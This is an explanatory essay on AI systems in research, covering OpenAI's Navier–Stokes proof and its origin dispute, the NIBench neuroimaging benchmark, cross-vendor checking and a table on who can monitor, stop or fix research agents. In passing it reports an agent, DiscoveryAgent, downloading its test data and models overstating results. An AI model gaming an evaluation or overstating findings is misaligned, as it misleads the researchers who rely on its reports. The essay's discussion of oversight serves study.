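Mathematics allows a much stronger check than searching logs. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's system proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, so the equations stop describing a real fluid.

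According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. They sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that, according to company representatives, a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

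The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that OpenAI put the Lean version of the proof in a public repository, where anyone can check it. Checking the proof takes a tiny fraction of the effort of producing it. Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before. A mathematician still has to read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the official problem, but this is far less work than reading the 166-page paper.

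Nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the search. The model was internal and still in training, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through. This does not affect the proof's validity.

### Where the idea came from

The same proof cannot settle a dispute about its origins. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying the same kind of problem. On 15 August they obtained a similar result, also with a smooth outside force, for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. They had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout the project and put their unpublished drafts into it.

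OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and later realized that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster was alarmed to learn that OpenAI's proof also used an outside force, because hardly anyone else was working on that approach. According to Live Science, he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone, but he wants an independent investigation.

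OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers the proofs significantly different, and its own result for the Euler equations involves no outside force. In its first account, it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* reports a firmer statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Those two months include the 15 August result but not the project's earlier months.

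The use of an outside force is weak evidence of copying, because the official problem allows one and OpenAI says it gave all four official versions to separate groups of agents. The general strategy was also public. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that the solution follows a strategy closely related to the work of Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whom OpenAI's paper cites. Buckmaster and Alpöge also built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, so the two efforts could resemble each other without any leak. OpenAI does say that the rumour prompted it to try the problem.

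None of this rules out an influence through training. Checking that a proof is valid doesn't reveal whether its idea came from a published paper, a private draft or the model. An investigator would need to search the model's training data for the drafts and examine the agents' prompts and the documents the agents read. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair its prompts, which would provide only part of that evidence.

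Open weights alone would not have settled the question, because only a fully open release includes the training data. For a closed model, the realistic option is an independent investigator with access to the company's records, as METR had at Anthropic.

*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on what people enter in personal Codex accounts unless they opt out, but by default does not train on data from business accounts or the API. It is unclear which terms applied to Buckmaster. A researcher with an unpublished idea can check the account settings, or use an open-weight model on their own computer so that no provider receives the drafts.

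The dispute may make mathematicians more secretive with one another as well as with AI companies. The mathematician Terence Tao warned, in remarks quoted by Live Science, that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. That would give people good reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

Credit within OpenAI's project is also unclear. The paper lists "OPENAI" as its only author, and *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous essay by a Belgian researcher, objects that this hides who contributed what. OpenAI's own account describes several human decisions. Its staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes after the success with the Euler equations, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group of agents to another.

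### Correct numbers and doubtful conclusions

Few sciences have anything like Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A computer can confirm that a medical analysis gives the reported figures, but someone still has to judge what those figures mean. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in neuroimaging, the study of brain scans.

Nineteen models attempted 56 tasks, from single operations to long sequences of processing steps. Some tasks included corrupted scans that the models were supposed to notice. Every model did each task twice, once with a protocol that specified the tools, steps and settings, and once with only the scientific goal and the required outputs. For most tasks, the score was the share of participants' scans for which the output passed every check.

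| Models | Scores with a protocol | Scores without a protocol | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 closed | 0.935 to 0.994 | 0.810 to 0.949 | 0.09 |
| 8 open-weight | 0.497 to 0.845 | 0.125 to 0.658 | 0.38 |

All the closed models beat all the open-weight ones both with and without a protocol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest each time. Its lead over the best open-weight model grew from 0.149 with a protocol to 0.291 without one. Without a protocol, the three best open-weight models lost the most on long sequences, an average of 0.61, compared with 0.14 on single operations.

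The comparison does not show how the best open-weight models would have done. Zhong and colleagues ran the open models locally, and the largest had 122 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Amazon's Ergo. The results apply mainly to models that a hospital or university laboratory might run itself. All the agents also used the same framework, built on Anthropic's software, and some open models might do better in a different one. Each model did each task only once per condition, so small differences are uncertain, but the gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance in single runs.

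The scoring may have been too strict in places. An agent without a protocol could lose points for choosing a scientifically sound method whose output differed from the reference answer. This probably explains only a small part of the open models' drop, because the same rules applied to the closed models, which lost much less.

In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra received data on 5,029 participants in a long-running Alzheimer's study. They had to decide whether the data supported or contradicted each of 36 claims, or left it undetermined. Each model judged every claim three times, for 108 judgements per model. When the researchers reran the agents' code, it reproduced the reported figures every time. But each model agreed with the experts' conclusion in only 79 cases, or 73.1%. Without any data, Claude had agreed in 59.3% of cases and GPT in 40.7%.

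One claim was that healthy people with two biological signs of Alzheimer's, amyloid and tau, develop dementia sooner than people with neither. Six of 36 people with both signs had developed it, compared with two of 342 with neither. The experts considered the claim supported because it held up under all 16 ways of analysing the data. GPT rated it undetermined in all three runs, citing the small number of cases. Yet in one of those runs, it estimated that the rate of progression was between 9 and 230 times as high in people with both signs as in people with neither.

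Claude made the opposite mistake with a claim that tau builds up faster in people who decline faster. The experts repeatedly resampled the participants at random and found support for the claim only 68% of the time, so they called it undetermined. Claude called it supported in all three runs. In one run, its uncertainty range included no link, but Claude gave more weight to 94% of its alternative analyses being significant. Those analyses reused the same participants, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

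A reviewer who only re-ran the code would have missed the errors in both conclusions. Finding them requires reading the argument, which reviewers can do from saved files whether the model is closed or open.

### A second model as a checker

A model could do some of this reading, but earlier evidence suggests that it should not check its own work. Ding and colleagues note that when GPT-4 graded the results of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent based on GPT-4, it could not reliably tell sound results from flawed ones. The argument for cross-vendor auditing is that a model from another company may have different weaknesses.

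The Alzheimer's test gives a rough estimate of the benefit of pairing models. Claude gave 18 overly certain judgements and 11 overly cautious ones, while GPT gave 7 and 22. If a laboratory accepted a definite conclusion only when both models reached it, at most 7 of the 108 combined judgements could be overly certain, compared with 18 for Claude alone. But the laboratory would also withhold between 22 and 33 conclusions that the evidence supported, depending on how far the two models' cautious errors overlap, and people would have to review those cases. As with the threshold for abstention, the exchange is worthwhile if a false claim does more harm than a delayed one.

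The checker could also be an open-weight model. For example, a journal could use one to compare each claim in a closed model's study with the saved records. The journal can publish the checker's exact version, prompts and settings, so anyone can repeat the check even after the closed model is withdrawn. If the journal runs the checker on its own machines, it doesn't have to send the unpublished paper to an AI company.

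Open-weight models are usually weaker, but the DiscoveryAgent experiment suggests that a weaker auditor can do well if the records are clear. Its three auditors were all closed models, so this still needs to be tested with open ones. Authors or their agents could also run a public checker in advance and reword the paper until it passes, so a journal would need to combine it with checks that authors cannot rehearse.

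Closed and open models can also divide the research itself. In NIBench, the open-weight models did much better with a protocol, so a laboratory could have a closed model draft the protocol, an expert correct it, and a local open-weight model process the patients' scans. The benchmark did not test this arrangement, but it did test a similar one, in which weaker models worked on new tasks using plain text notes on what strong models had learned from earlier tasks. The score of the small open-weight model GLM-4.7-flash rose from 0.363 with its own notes to 0.452 with notes from Claude Opus 4.8, and the score of Qwen3.6 35B rose from 0.482 to 0.548. These gains are useful, but both models remained well behind the closed ones.

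### Who can step in

The choice of model also decides who has control during the research. Someone has to notice misuse, stop a run that goes wrong, keep the model version unchanged and repair faults. The table compares three common arrangements.

| Control | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model on a hosting service | Open-weight model on the group's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Research group and provider | Research group and host | Research group |
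| Stop a run | Either; the provider can also cut off every user | Either, though users can move to another host | Research group |
| Fix the version | Provider, until it retires the model | Host; the group can keep its own copy | Research group |
| Repair a fault in the model | Provider, for all users | Developer, if the host installs the new version | Group, by fine-tuning or replacing the model |
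| Keep logs | Both, but only the provider has the full chain of thought | Both | Group, including activations if it wants them |
| Answer to an AI regulator | Mainly the provider | Mainly the model's developer | The developer, and the group if it changes the model significantly |
| Answer to a journal or funder | The paper's authors | The paper's authors | The paper's authors |

If a research agent starts to design a dangerous virus, a closed model's provider may notice and suspend the account, but when a laboratory runs its own copy of an open-weight model, nobody outside the laboratory can do either. Outside monitoring is therefore a strong reason to prefer a closed model for research this dangerous. It matters much less for a study of galaxies, where the greater risk may be that the provider changes or retires the model halfway through.

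Many problems can be fixed without changing the model. The researchers could undo DiscoveryAgent's download of its test data, whichever model it used, because they controlled the surrounding software and had saved everything. But a tendency to overstate results comes from the model itself. A group without the weights cannot remove it by retraining, and has to change the instructions, add a checker or wait for the provider to fix the model.

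The table assumes that the provider and the research group are separate. In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI developed the model, ran the agents, monitored them, kept the logs and wrote the paper. It says it applied the same monitoring and isolation as in its other tests of frontier models, but no outside group operated any of these controls. A university that uses a closed model can at least compare the provider's account with its own record of what it asked and received. When a company does research with its own unreleased model, outsiders depend on whatever it chooses to publish.

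### Rules for publishing and funding

Journals, conferences and funders have mostly made rules for the people who use AI in research. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has advised journals to have authors disclose how they used AI and not to accept chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot take responsibility for a paper. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, required disclosure for its 2026 meeting and held authors responsible for everything they submitted. The US National Institutes of Health announced in 2025 that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. It also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year.

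These rules make clear who is to blame for a false claim, but they do little to help anyone detect one. They also treat closed and open models alike. A paper can comply with all of them even if its authors kept no trace and the model no longer exists.

Ding and colleagues propose a checklist for reviewers that links each disclosure to the failure it is meant to expose and states the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. In their survey, they looked for code, seeds, traces, the rule for selecting results, how novelty was checked, and where people intervened. A group can supply all of these without publishing a model's weights.

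Reviewers could reasonably ask for different evidence from different kinds of papers. For a formal proof, the proof file and the sources of the main ideas may be enough. A paper based on data also needs traces and a record of discarded analyses, because rerunning the final code would not reveal that the agents had tried fifty methods and reported one. If a paper claims that a system can make discoveries by itself, reviewers also need evidence from outside the system. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that used their own results to decide what to do next, but only one in which an external measurement had validated the results during that process, and that system was older than today's language-model agents.

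The Clay Mathematics Institute already relies on outside judgement. According to Popular AI, the institute considers a solution for the Millennium Prize only after it has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.
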